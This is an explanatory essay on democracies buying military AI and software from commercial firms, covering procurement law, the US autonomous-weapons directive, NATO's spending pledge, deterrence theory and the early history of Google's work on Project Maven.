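# The Defence Needs of Liberal Democracies and the Case for Technology Firms Supplying the Military

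## Why democracies came to buy military technology from software firms

Liberal democracies keep their armed forces under elected governments and buy most of their equipment from private companies. During the Cold War the leading suppliers were specialist arms makers, whose main customer was the state. Since the late 2010s defence ministries have also bought from commercial software firms: cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, data companies such as Palantir, and developers of large AI models such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The largest buyer is the US defence department, the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

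Many politicians, officers and executives welcome the change. They believe that democracies need strong armed forces to deter hostile states, and that the firms with the best technology should supply them. Some firms are willing to sell to the military only with limits on how their technology is used. Opponents, including employees, activists and scholars, doubt that more arms make a country safer, object to these firms providing them, or both.

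### Who decides

Civilian control is the principle that elected officials, and those answerable to them, decide how a country uses armed force, while officers advise and carry out orders. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise forces and fund them, and makes the president their commander. But Congress last declared war in 1942, and presidents have since ordered many operations on their own authority or under looser authorisations. In Germany, parliament must approve armed deployments abroad, whereas a British government can legally order one without a parliamentary vote.

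Congress also has a say over particular weapons. Each year it passes a defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act, which can specify what the Pentagon may build, must test and must report. Separate spending laws provide the money.

Both sides of the argument over technology firms appeal to civilian control. President Trump's June 2026 order on military and intelligence AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), invokes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process down to the people who carry out the mission. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which the forces depend. On this view, a firm that forbids certain military uses puts an executive's judgment above that of an elected president. Critics reply that a chain of command binds soldiers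 and officials but does not oblige a private company to sell, and that elected legislators are also entitled to set limits. That reply seems right, but it does not settle what should happen where Congress has set no limit.

### Where the research went

Governments turned to commercial firms largely because the research had moved there. Gallo's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* puts US defence research at 36% of the world's research and development spending in 1960. A defence ministry with that share could set the direction of whole fields, which it can no longer do. *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), from the US government's statistical agency for science, NCSES, shows the federal share of American research and development falling from 67% in 1964 to 18% in 2022, while the business share rose from 31% to 75%. For 2024, NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937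 Billion in 2023* estimates that business paid for $592 billion of a $792 billion total and the federal government for $148 billion, in 2017 dollars.

Most of that business money goes on developing products, but business also pays for a growing share of the underlying research. Its share of funding for US basic and applied research rose from 38% in 2010 to 50% in 2022, while the federal government's fell from 45% to 34%, according to NCSES's *Business Sector Funded Half of U.S. Research Performance in 2022*.

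People often describe all this as the decline of the state laboratory, which is not quite what happened. The agency also tracks who does the work that federal money pays for:

| Federally funded research, by who does it (billions of 2017 dollars) | 1964 | 1987 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal laboratories and research centres | 26.2 | 38.4 | 63.7 |
| Businesses | 44.6 | 54.1 | 28.3 |
| Universities | 6.1 | 14.6 | 45.6 |

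Federal laboratories more than doubled their spending. But research that companies did under government contract, the traditional business of the arms and aerospace industry, peaked in 1987 and had fallen by more than half by 2000. Meanwhile, research that businesses funded themselves grew to about twenty times the size of that contract work.

These figures cover every field, including medicines and space, and the Moon programme accounts for much of the 1964 peak. They show that the state lost its dominance as a funder, but not that commercial firms lead in every military technology.

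Skilled staff are harder to count than dollars, but research budgets pay largely for researchers, so engineers have probably moved to where the money is spent. The White House memorandum treats the shortage of AI specialists in government as real. It orders agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and to set up a reserve of outside experts they can call on.

This commercial research often produces dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, such as cloud computing or image recognition. A company that earns most of its money selling such products to businesses and consumers can refuse military work or set its own terms, which a company that depends on missile contracts from a single customer can hardly do.

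### From prototype to programme

Buying a weapon ordinarily starts when military staff write a requirement setting out what they need. Officials then find room for it in a budget that Congress will vote on a year or more later, companies compete, and the winner develops, tests and then produces the system. A system that earns a continuing line in the budget becomes a "programme of record", which suppliers prize because the money then tends to come every year. This process was designed for ships and aircraft that serve for decades, but an AI model may be out of date before the first payment arrives.

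US law lets the Pentagon buy new technology more quickly through prototype agreements, which are contracts outside most of the normal purchasing rules that have a firm build and demonstrate something new. If the firm won the agreement in a competition and the prototype works, the Pentagon can hire the same firm for production without holding another competition. It brought in several AI laboratories through such agreements in 2025. The drawback is that an early, small competition may decide a much larger purchase. Firms also take a risk, because many prototypes work but never receive lasting funding.

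The present administration considers even this too slow. The memorandum gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors and close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command is meant to fix a buying system that lags behind the technology.

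Even with a contract, software needs approval from security officials before it can run on military networks, especially classified ones. A general AI model also lacks the unit's maps, sensor feeds and intelligence reports. A contractor such as Palantir, whose platforms already run on those networks, connects the model to this data and provides the user interface, while a cloud provider supplies the computers. Anthropic's Claude models reached classified networks this way from late 2024, running inside Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud.

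So a single query from a headquarters can depend on three companies with separate contracts. The model's developer may see little of what the users do. Its usage policy, the contractual list of what customers may not do with the product, applies to the military user only if the contracts in between include it. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including those that serve only as subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

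### Office software, decision support and weapons

"Supplying the military" covers very different products, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. A ministry uses general office software as any large employer does, for email, payroll, translation, drafting and writing code. A decision-support system gathers data and proposes options or targets, leaving the formal decision to a person. One example is Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for identifying objects in drone video, which Google staff protested against in 2018. A weapon applies the force itself, and its software may steer it, choose its target or both.

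The distinction matters because a firm can reasonably sell one of these and refuse another. But it is less clear than it looks, because the same general-purpose model can summarise a personnel memo and rank targets with no change to the product. Decision support has also expanded. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, that the Pentagon had used many such systems to plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. Clark said planners once asked software how to hit a given target, and now also ask it what to attack and with what.

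Clark's description suggests that software can take over much of the judgment while a person still gives the order. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, concludes in *Defining Autonomy* that the "kill chain", the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system. The rules for weapons would then cover much decision-support software that now falls outside them.

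### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Those rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition depends on whether the weapon or an operator selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

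| Type of weapon | Common label | What the operator does | Extra senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | "In the loop" | Selects the target or specific group of targets; the weapon may track it, time the shot and home in | No |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | "On the loop" | Watches, and can stop an attack that the weapon has begun | Yes, except for certain defences against equipment such as incoming missiles |
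| Autonomous, unsupervised | "Out of the loop" | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for example) against equipment |

US policy does not prohibit developing or using weapons of the last type, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), though many people believe that the directive bans them. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found the same misreading inside the Pentagon. The directive requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve a covered weapon before formal development, and a similar trio to approve it again before it enters operational use. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for new instructions, that testers have tried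 it against realistic enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A prototype in operational use counts as fielded, so a quick purchase does not avoid the second approval. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the whole review in cases of "urgent military need", though Congress has since required notice of any waiver.

The deciding factor, then, is whether an operator has selected the target. The directive allows the operator to select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a case that this rule does not settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt down the tanks one at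 a time, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person chose, and whether the commander is responsible for a mistake.

Whatever its category, every system must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Neither the directive nor anyone else has defined this phrase. US officials defend the vagueness as deliberate. A ship's gun has seconds to stop a missile over open sea, while a ground robot in a city has more time and far more people around it, and one fixed rule would suit neither. The Congressional Research Service notes that the standard does not require manual control of each shot. A person's decision about when, where and how to use the weapon can be enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had revised the directive without clearing up the ambiguity. Allied wording is hardly more precise.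 The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO.

The US government defends autonomous weapons partly on humanitarian grounds, arguing that automated targeting can be more accurate and so put fewer civilians at risk. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban because they doubt that such weapons can comply with the law of war or that anyone would be held responsible for their errors. It is uncertain whether the United States fields a fully autonomous offensive weapon. Tan found no reports of one, but no official denial either.

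The directive is also weak because it is only policy. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out to Congress in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the Pentagon can rewrite it at any time without a vote. A rewrite was a real prospect, because the June memorandum had ordered an update within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September with no new text publicly reported.

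Senators have tried to put the main points into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence policy act would write the review process into law, require records of how systems select targets, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft also urges the Pentagon to use more autonomy, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. Congress was still weighing safeguards in late October, according to Price (2026) in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*.

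### Four questions for every case

The usual argument for arming is deterrence, or preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. The usual objection is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive arming makes another feel less safe and arm in turn. Defence ministries and their suppliers both gain from a frightening account of the threat, so hostile states' past actions and current capabilities are better evidence of military need than ministries' or suppliers' statements.

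A real military need does not show that a particular firm's product meets it. The research figures show that commercial firms have the money and probably the engineers, but they don't show that the firms' software works in combat. Test results and combat records are evidence of that. It also matters whether another supplier could have done the job equally well.

Limits on how the military uses a supplier's technology can come from law, Pentagon policy or the supplier's contract. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" (also worded "all lawful uses") of their AI models. A contract on those terms removes the supplier's own limits and leaves only those in law and policy. How much that matters depends on how much law there is, and for autonomous weapons the most detailed American rules are still in a directive that the Pentagon can change.

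Employees who object to military work can petition, refuse an assignment or resign. A company can decline a contract, insist on its usage policy or go to court, and voters and legislators can change the rules for everyone. The government's options range from ending contracts to designating a supplier a supply chain risk. That designation is a formal finding that the supplier's product threatens national security, and it shuts the supplier out of defence systems and contracts. How much a refusal achieves also depends on whether a competitor will take the work.

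## NATO's five per cent pledge and the argument for strong armed forces

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a defence pact of 32 countries in Europe and North America, which promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. At a summit in The Hague on 25 June 2025, their leaders agreed to spend 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year on defence and security by 2035, up from the previous target of 2%. Supporters of the increase argue that countries need to be able to defend themselves and deter attacks. People who want technology firms to supply the military start from the same two arguments.

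### What the members promised

NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025) splits the 5% into two parts. At least 3.5% of GDP must go on core defence, which by NATO's definition includes pay, pensions, equipment, operations and research but excludes civil defence. Up to another 1.5% can go on related purposes, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies and strengthening the arms industry. Governments may count direct aid to Ukraine's defence towards the 5%. Each must submit annual plans showing a "credible, incremental path" to the 3.5%, and in 2029 the members will review the path and the split.

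The leaders cited terrorism and the long-term threat from Russia, but American pressure was clearly another reason. Cook and Fraser's *NATO chief demands allies present credible plans to reach defense spending targets* (2026) reports that President Trump has previously threatened not to defend members that spend too little. Spain endorsed the goal but said it could meet NATO's military requirements for less money. It obtained an exemption, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026).

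The 3.5% is the part of the pledge that would pay for forces, while the 1.5% category is so loose that it may add little. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), which compiles independent figures on military spending, criticises NATO for giving little guidance on what belongs in the 1.5% category. Governments can therefore relabel civilian projects as security spending, as Italy reportedly tried to do in 2025 with a bridge to Sicily.

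### How far they have got

CSIS estimates that NATO's European members and Canada raised defence spending by 33% in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and by another 54% in the three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Defence Spending* (2026), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, analyses the country figures that NATO released in July 2026. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) has the only recent figures for defence-related spending.

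| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Core spending by European members and Canada, share of GDP | 2.3% | 2.53% |
| Members at 3.5% or more | 4 | 5 |
| Members with armed forces that are still below 2% | 3 | 1 |
| Members at 1.5% for related spending | no figure | 17 |

Five NATO members are spending more than 3.5% of GDP on defence this year: Greece (3.65%), Poland (4.68%), Latvia (4.92%), Estonia (5.11%) and Lithuania (5.33%). All but Greece border Russia, and Greece has long armed mainly against Turkey, a fellow member. The United States, which pressed hardest for the pledge, spends a little over 3%. *124.7 billion euros* (2026), published on a website that promotes Germany abroad, reports that Germany's share rose from 2.22% to 2.69% in a year. Britain has promised 3% by 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *Rutte calls for stronger Atlantic Alliance amid UK’s defence spending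 pledge* (2026).

These figures are less reliable than they look. Just before the July 2026 summit in Ankara, CSIS counted every member with armed forces as having reached 2% in 2025. NATO then replaced planned spending with actual spending, which put Albania, Czechia and Slovenia below 2%. SIPRI, which uses its own definition of military spending, finds only two members above 3.5% in 2025 and only 23 at 2% or more, compared with 28 in NATO's figures. NATO's estimate for Canada was $5 billion higher than SIPRI's, and NATO did not disclose what the extra money covered.

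NATO's European members and Canada will spend about $634 billion on defence in 2026 at 2021 prices, according to ICDS. Reaching 3.5% of GDP would take roughly $240 billion more a year with their economies at their present size. Their average share needs to rise by about 0.11 percentage points a year until 2035, and it rose by about 0.2 in the latest year. The group is therefore ahead of schedule on average, though France, Italy and Britain are struggling to find the money.

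### Self-defence and deterrence

Most people accept that a person may use force to stop a murderer, and that a state may do the same on behalf of its citizens. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack. The people of a conquered democracy also lose the power to choose and dismiss their rulers. Raising and training an army takes too long to start after an invasion has begun, so the right to resist would be of little use if states were not also allowed to prepare beforehand.

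This argument justifies having forces that could fight, and deterrence adds the hope that they won't have to. Suppose a hostile state values a piece of its neighbour's territory at 100. It multiplies this value by its chance of success, then subtracts the harm it expects to suffer from the war, in lives, money and sanctions, whether it wins or loses.

| Defender's forces | Chance of success | Chance × gain of 100 | Cost | Expected result of attacking |
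|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.6 | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Strong | 0.3 | 30 | 50 | −20 |

Against weak forces the attack pays. Against strong ones it doesn't, and an attacker that reasons this way stays at home.

The lower chance of success matters more here than the attacker's higher losses. If the defender had only raised those losses to 50, attacking would still have been worthwhile (60 − 50 = 10), whereas halving the chance of success would have been enough to make it a net loss (30 − 40 = −10). Strategists call the effort to make an attack fail "deterrence by denial", and the threat to make it painful "deterrence by punishment". Punishment would matter more in other cases, above all where the defender has nuclear weapons.

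Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of its chance of winning. An attacker that wrongly believes its chance is still 0.6 expects to gain 10 even against the strong forces, so it invades and probably loses. Forces therefore deter best when the other side can see them and takes them seriously, which is one reason armies hold exercises in public.

An ally's promise affects the attacker's calculation in the same way. Suppose the attacker's result is +20 if the defender fights alone and −20 if its allies join in. If the attacker thinks the allies are as likely as not to come, its expected result is zero. If it thinks they are less likely than that, it expects to gain by attacking. This is why Trump's threats matter to the European members whatever they spend themselves. CSIS reports that in June 2026 Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and criticised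 members that lacked a credible plan. Members are increasing their spending partly to keep the American promise believable and partly to protect themselves in case it isn't. The United States also has reasons to keep its word. Good Authority, a political science site, points out that strong countries receive bases, diplomatic support and influence in return for their guarantees.

The example also assumes that staying at peace is worth zero to the attacker, which can be wrong. If a government thinks waiting will leave it 30 worse off, because its rival is growing stronger and may strike first, an attack with an expected result of −20 looks better. More weapons for the defender could make that fear worse.

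### How the same purchase can start an arms race

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of this problem, the security dilemma, in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, are each deciding whether to buy long-range missiles, and both want only to be safe. The table follows Jervis's reasoning and scores each outcome from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's score first.

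| | B holds back | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A buys** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best, because it is cheap and nobody is frightened. Each most fears holding back while the other arms, so A's choice depends on how far it trusts B. If the chance that B holds back is *q*, then holding back is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, to A, and buying missiles is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Holding back is better only if *q* is above one half. If A puts *q* at 0.4, holding back is worth 2.2 and buying is worth 2.4, so A buys. B sees the missiles and does better by buying too. Although neither meant to attack, both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

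These could be the same missiles that changed +20 to −20 in the deterrence example. A weapon that lowers a neighbour's chance of invading successfully may also raise its owner's chance of doing so, and B can see the weapon but not what its owner intends to do with it.

Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders have the military advantage, and on whether governments can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If the purchase is short-range air defence that cannot reach the other country, being the only one without it is a minor disadvantage, with a payoff of, say, 3 rather than 1. Restraint is then worth 3 + *q*, which is more than 2 + *q* whatever A believes about B, so the race never starts.

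Few real military purchases are clearly offensive or defensive. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) lists "deep precision strike" alongside air and missile defence among the allies' investments. Deep-strike weapons can hit targets far inside Russia, and even missile defence can alarm a rival if it would limit the damage the rival could do in retaliation. Software is harder still to classify, since a program that finds targets for an army repelling an invasion can do the same for an invading army.

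The table applies only if both states would rather be left alone. If B wants A's land, A's restraint only improves B's chance of taking it. In an earlier book, Jervis called these two cases the spiral model and the deterrence model. The policy that works in one is dangerous in the other, so the dispute over rearmament is largely about what the rival wants.

For Europe, the record fits the deterrence model better. NATO's European members and Canada spent 1.4% of GDP on defence in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, and their large increases came after Russia's attacks. Critics who hold the West responsible usually blame NATO's expansion towards Russia's borders rather than high military spending. But a spiral can still develop, whoever caused the first war. SIPRI estimates that Russia's military spending roughly doubled in real terms between 2016 and 2025, while that of Central and Western Europe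 rose by 81%.

### Whether defence pacts deter

If deterrence works, countries whose allies have promised to defend them should suffer fewer attacks. Political scientists have tested this with the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions dataset, which records members' obligations under each alliance signed since 1815. Brett Ashley Leeds, who leads the project, published an early test, *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, in 2003. Leeds examined pairs of states from 1816 to 1944 to see whether one had started a militarised dispute with the other, meaning that it threatened, displayed or used force. Disputes were less likely when the potential target had allies pledged to defend it, and more likely when other states had promised the potential attacker that they would help it attack or stay neutral.

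Jesse Johnson and Leeds extended the test to 2001 in a 2011 article. Their data list each pair of countries twice for every year, once with each country as the possible attacker. Johnson and Leeds counted a pact only if it could plausibly have deterred that particular attacker, as Williams explains in the textbook chapter *Alliances and War*, so they left out, for instance, secret pacts and pacts whose terms did not cover that attacker. Countries with a relevant pact were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others, according to Rice University's summary, *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011). The second finding counts against the common worry that a protected state will behave recklessly because its allies share the consequences.

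Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, disagreed. They thought it more revealing to follow states over time. Their data consist of ten-year windows that record whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and how much conflict it had before and after. If alliances deter, conflict should fall after a state signs one. They found no such fall and argued that new alliances can provoke conflict. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* concluded from this that governments should judge alliances by their other benefits.

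The reasons states sign pacts can bias both designs. Governments look for allies when they see danger coming, so a rise in conflict afterwards may be the danger they foresaw rather than an effect of the pact. Comparing allied states with unallied ones can instead make pacts look more protective than they are. A great power may refuse to guarantee a country that it expects to have to fight for, which would leave the allied group safer from the start.

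In *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson replied that their finding holds under many of the changes their critics made. James Morrow then built a formal model of when pacts should deter or provoke, and reanalysed the data used by Leeds and Johnson and by their critics in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* The results suggest that pacts deter where the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only where they have none. Williams found no significant effect in either direction for the years 1816 to 2014, but attributed this mainly to using a cruder measure that counted nearly any defence pact.

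Morrow's condition fits NATO and Russia, which have a long and recent history of hostility, so the research gives moderate support to the case for the alliance. It gives much less support to the 5% target, because all these studies test the effect of having a promise of defence, not whether members who spend 3.5% of GDP deter an attack better than members who spend 2.5%.

### Objections to keeping strong forces

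Pacifists deny that a right of self-defence justifies having an army. Some think killing is always wrong. Others argue that modern war kills so many people who have done nothing to deserve it, including children and conscripts, that hardly any real war is justified, and that preparing for one is therefore wrong too. Many pacifists propose civilian resistance instead, using strikes, boycotts and mass disobedience to make the country useless to an occupier. They can cite Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's comparison of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, which found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones.

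Most of the successful nonviolent campaigns, however, opposed a country's own rulers, who need their people to work and obey. An invader that wants the land, and will deport or kill whoever lives there, needs far less cooperation. Civilian resistance could well add to an attacker's expected losses, but it does little to reduce the chance of seizing territory, which mattered most in the worked example. Pacifists have a stronger argument when they say that deterrence sometimes fails, and that strong forces then make the war more destructive.

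In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that states should in time abolish permanent armies, because an army always ready for war threatens neighbouring states and drives them to compete without limit. He thought the expense of keeping such armies in peacetime eventually becomes a heavier burden than a short war, and governments attack to be rid of it. He also held that hiring men to kill or die treats them as tools of the state. But he was not a pacifist, and he approved of citizens training voluntarily from time to time to defend their country.

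Some countries still rely on something like Kant's citizen force. Finland and Switzerland, for example, would fill most of their wartime ranks with reservists. Both also keep a professional core, because air defence and cyber security need full-time specialists. Kant wrote that standing armies should be abolished "in time", as part of a larger plan in which states would become republics and join a federation of peace. A state that disarmed while its neighbour did not would be following only part of that plan.

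The American founders feared that an army could threaten liberty at home. James Madison warned the Constitutional Convention that the means of defence against foreign danger had always been instruments of tyranny at home. Alexander Hamilton, who wanted a capable national army, conceded in *Federalist* No. 8 that people under constant threat become "willing to run the risk of being less free". The Constitution accordingly forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. There is some support for the founders' fear in later history, as officers seized power in Turkey in 1960 and 1980 and in Greece in 1967, when both countries belonged to NATO.

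Supporters of strong armed forces usually reply that civilian control works. The United States and Britain have kept large permanent forces for generations without a coup, and an unarmed democracy can still lose its freedom to a foreign army. The reply is sound where legislatures and courts help exercise that control. But because it depends on civilian control, every increase in military power needs matching attention to who commands it, including at home, where the tools used to find enemies abroad can also be used to watch citizens.

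In his farewell address in January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, said that the United States had been right to create a permanent arms industry, but warned against the "unwarranted influence" of a "military-industrial complex". Firms, officers and members of Congress from districts with arms factories all gain from higher spending, and together they can push it beyond what the country needs. In the late 1950s, for example, politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead.

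Nobody has a complete answer to Eisenhower. Defenders of high spending say that a warning can be true even when the people giving it stand to gain, and that any democracy can adopt the remedy Eisenhower recommended, an "alert and knowledgeable citizenry". That is harder when voters cannot see what they are paying for. SIPRI says that NATO publishes neither a breakdown of its spending figures nor the technical details behind them, so outsiders find it increasingly hard to check them. In a less quoted passage, Eisenhower also warned that a "scientific-technological elite" could capture public policy, a warning that applies rather directly to software firms.

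The philosopher Ned Dobos brings several of these worries together in *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine* (2020), which asks whether a state should keep an army at all, given the harm it can do even in peacetime. Ethicists usually take the army's existence for granted and ask when a state may go to war. Military training works to overcome recruits' resistance to killing, which can damage them morally and psychologically. An army may overthrow its government or provoke the attack it exists to prevent. Leaders with a powerful army may use it in unjust wars they would otherwise have avoided, and military values can spread into policing and civilian life. Dobos argues that a state has to show that its army's benefits outweigh these harms, and that for some states they may not, but does not conclude that every country should disband its forces.

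Costa Rica, the standard example, abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has remained a stable democracy. Iceland, a NATO member, has no armed forces either. But treaties with countries that do have armies protect both, and neither borders a state that has recently annexed a neighbour's land. Estonia does, and the risk of invasion there probably outweighs the drawbacks Dobos lists. Dobos's challenge is much harder to meet for a country with no plausible invader.

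Finally, money spent on defence cannot be spent on other things. Eisenhower made this point too, saying in a 1953 speech that one heavy bomber cost as much as modern brick schools in more than 30 cities. Britain has cut its foreign aid budget to pay for defence, as SIPRI notes, and will probably need higher taxes or further cuts to keep funding it. Germany changed its borrowing rules to finance defence with debt, which later taxpayers will have to repay. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called the 5% target incompatible with the country's welfare state.

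Supporters counter by pointing to the cost of war. Ukraine's military spending in 2025 was about 40% of GDP and 63% of all government spending. European Union countries spend nearly a fifth of GDP on social protection, so an extra 1% of GDP for defence would be painful but would not end the welfare state. Suppose a major war would cost NATO's European members and Canada $10 trillion, about 40% of one year's GDP. An additional $240 billion a year for defence would then pay for itself in purely financial terms if it lowered the yearly chance of such a war by 2.4 percentage points. If deaths are also counted, a much smaller reduction would justify the spending. But no one can measure how much the spending would reduce the risk, so both sides rely on guesses.

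### How much force, and whose products

Self-defence and deterrence are good reasons for a democracy near an aggressive neighbour to have forces strong enough to make an attack look too risky, with some margin in case the attacker misjudges. Beyond that margin, more spending adds little deterrence and may frighten a rival into arming. This argument does not show that the right figure is 5%, or 3.5%. Members tied the 3.5% to NATO's capability targets, which list the forces each should provide, but governments keep those targets secret, so the public cannot check the calculation.

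NATO's European members spent $559 billion in 2025 and Russia an estimated $190 billion, according to SIPRI, so a sceptic can fairly ask why Europe needs to spend more. These figures overstate Europe's advantage, because SIPRI converts at market exchange rates and soldiers and shells cost less in Russia. Europe's spending is also split among many national forces that duplicate one another and depend on the United States for intelligence and other support. These are reasons to buy different things and to buy them jointly, at least as much as to spend more. ICDS lists the cancellation of the Future Combat Air System, a joint European fighter project, among the setbacks to cooperation. It also notes that many official sources expect Russia to be able to challenge NATO well before 2035, so what European members have delivered by 2030 probably matters more than the percentage of GDP they spend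 in 2035.

Some of the new money will go to technology. The European Defence Agency's *EU defence spending* (2026) projects that EU members' spending on defence research and development will rise from €17 billion in 2025 to €20 billion in 2026. NATO's leaders said in Ankara that they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". So governments want what software firms make, but they could get it from a specialist arms maker, a state laboratory, a start-up founded for the purpose or a company that mostly sells to consumers. The case for strong forces is not a reason to prefer any one of these suppliers.

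A country's duty to defend itself does not fall on each of its companies, just as its need for farmers does not oblige any particular person to farm. A firm that refuses military work weakens deterrence only to the extent that its replacement is worse. In the worked example, strong forces held the attacker's chance of success to 0.3. If the next-best supplier's product lets it rise to 0.35, attacking still has an expected result of −15, so the refusal does not lead to an attack. If the chance rises to 0.55, the expected result is +5 and the attack goes ahead. Supporters of military work by the leading technology firms therefore need to show, product by product, that those firms are much better than their rivals.

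## Google and Project Maven

By 2017 the Pentagon had millions of hours of drone video, much of it from the war against Islamic State, and too few analysts to go through it. On 26 April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a small team to bring machine learning into military operations quickly, in a Department of Defense memo titled *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. The team's first job was to build software that could sort the drone footage, Breaking Defense (2017) reported.

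Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran the project day to day. Much of what is known about it comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Cukor's group won Work over with a modest demonstration, in which a model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. A colleague had paid a start-up $120,000 to train the model on unclassified drone video.

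Cukor wanted Google to build the actual system. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor first tried DeepMind and Google Brain, the company's two leading research groups, without success. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, agreed. Cukor hoped it would supply algorithms that recognise objects in video and a map display that would work as a kind of Google Earth for war. Google's departure from the project affected the two parts differently.

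### What the software did to the video

An object-recognition model learns from stored footage in which people have marked each truck, building or person. Training adjusts the model until it can find similar objects in footage it has not seen. Maven began with 38 classes of object. In an article on the Department of Defense website, Cukor described them as the things the military most needed to detect in the fight against Islamic State.

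Once trained, the model examines live video as a series of still images. Where it finds something that resembles one of its classes, it records the position and the label, and the viewing software marks the spot on the analyst's screen. Tracking software then links the marks from one image to the next so that the analyst can follow a vehicle or a person. The analyst decides whether the label is right and whether it matters.

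Conger and Cameron report in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that Google told them it was providing access to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. The company said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". But an internal timeline obtained by The Intercept describes Google engineers also working continually with the military to improve detection, classification, limited tracking and the user interface.

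The early results were poor. The team sent its first algorithms to Somalia at the end of 2017. The algorithms analysed each still image separately, so the marks flickered on and off and distracted the operators. The special forces soon disconnected the system. With help from a contractor, they later found some uses for it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human analyst had missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong, according to Kraus. An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had described a "frankly incredible success", and the contrast is a reason to be wary of first reports about military AI.

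### A contract few employees knew about

Google worked as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, an established government supplier, and was not named in any announcement. According to emails from September 2017, published by The Intercept in *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team expected the budget to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. Black also thought the work would help Google compete for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

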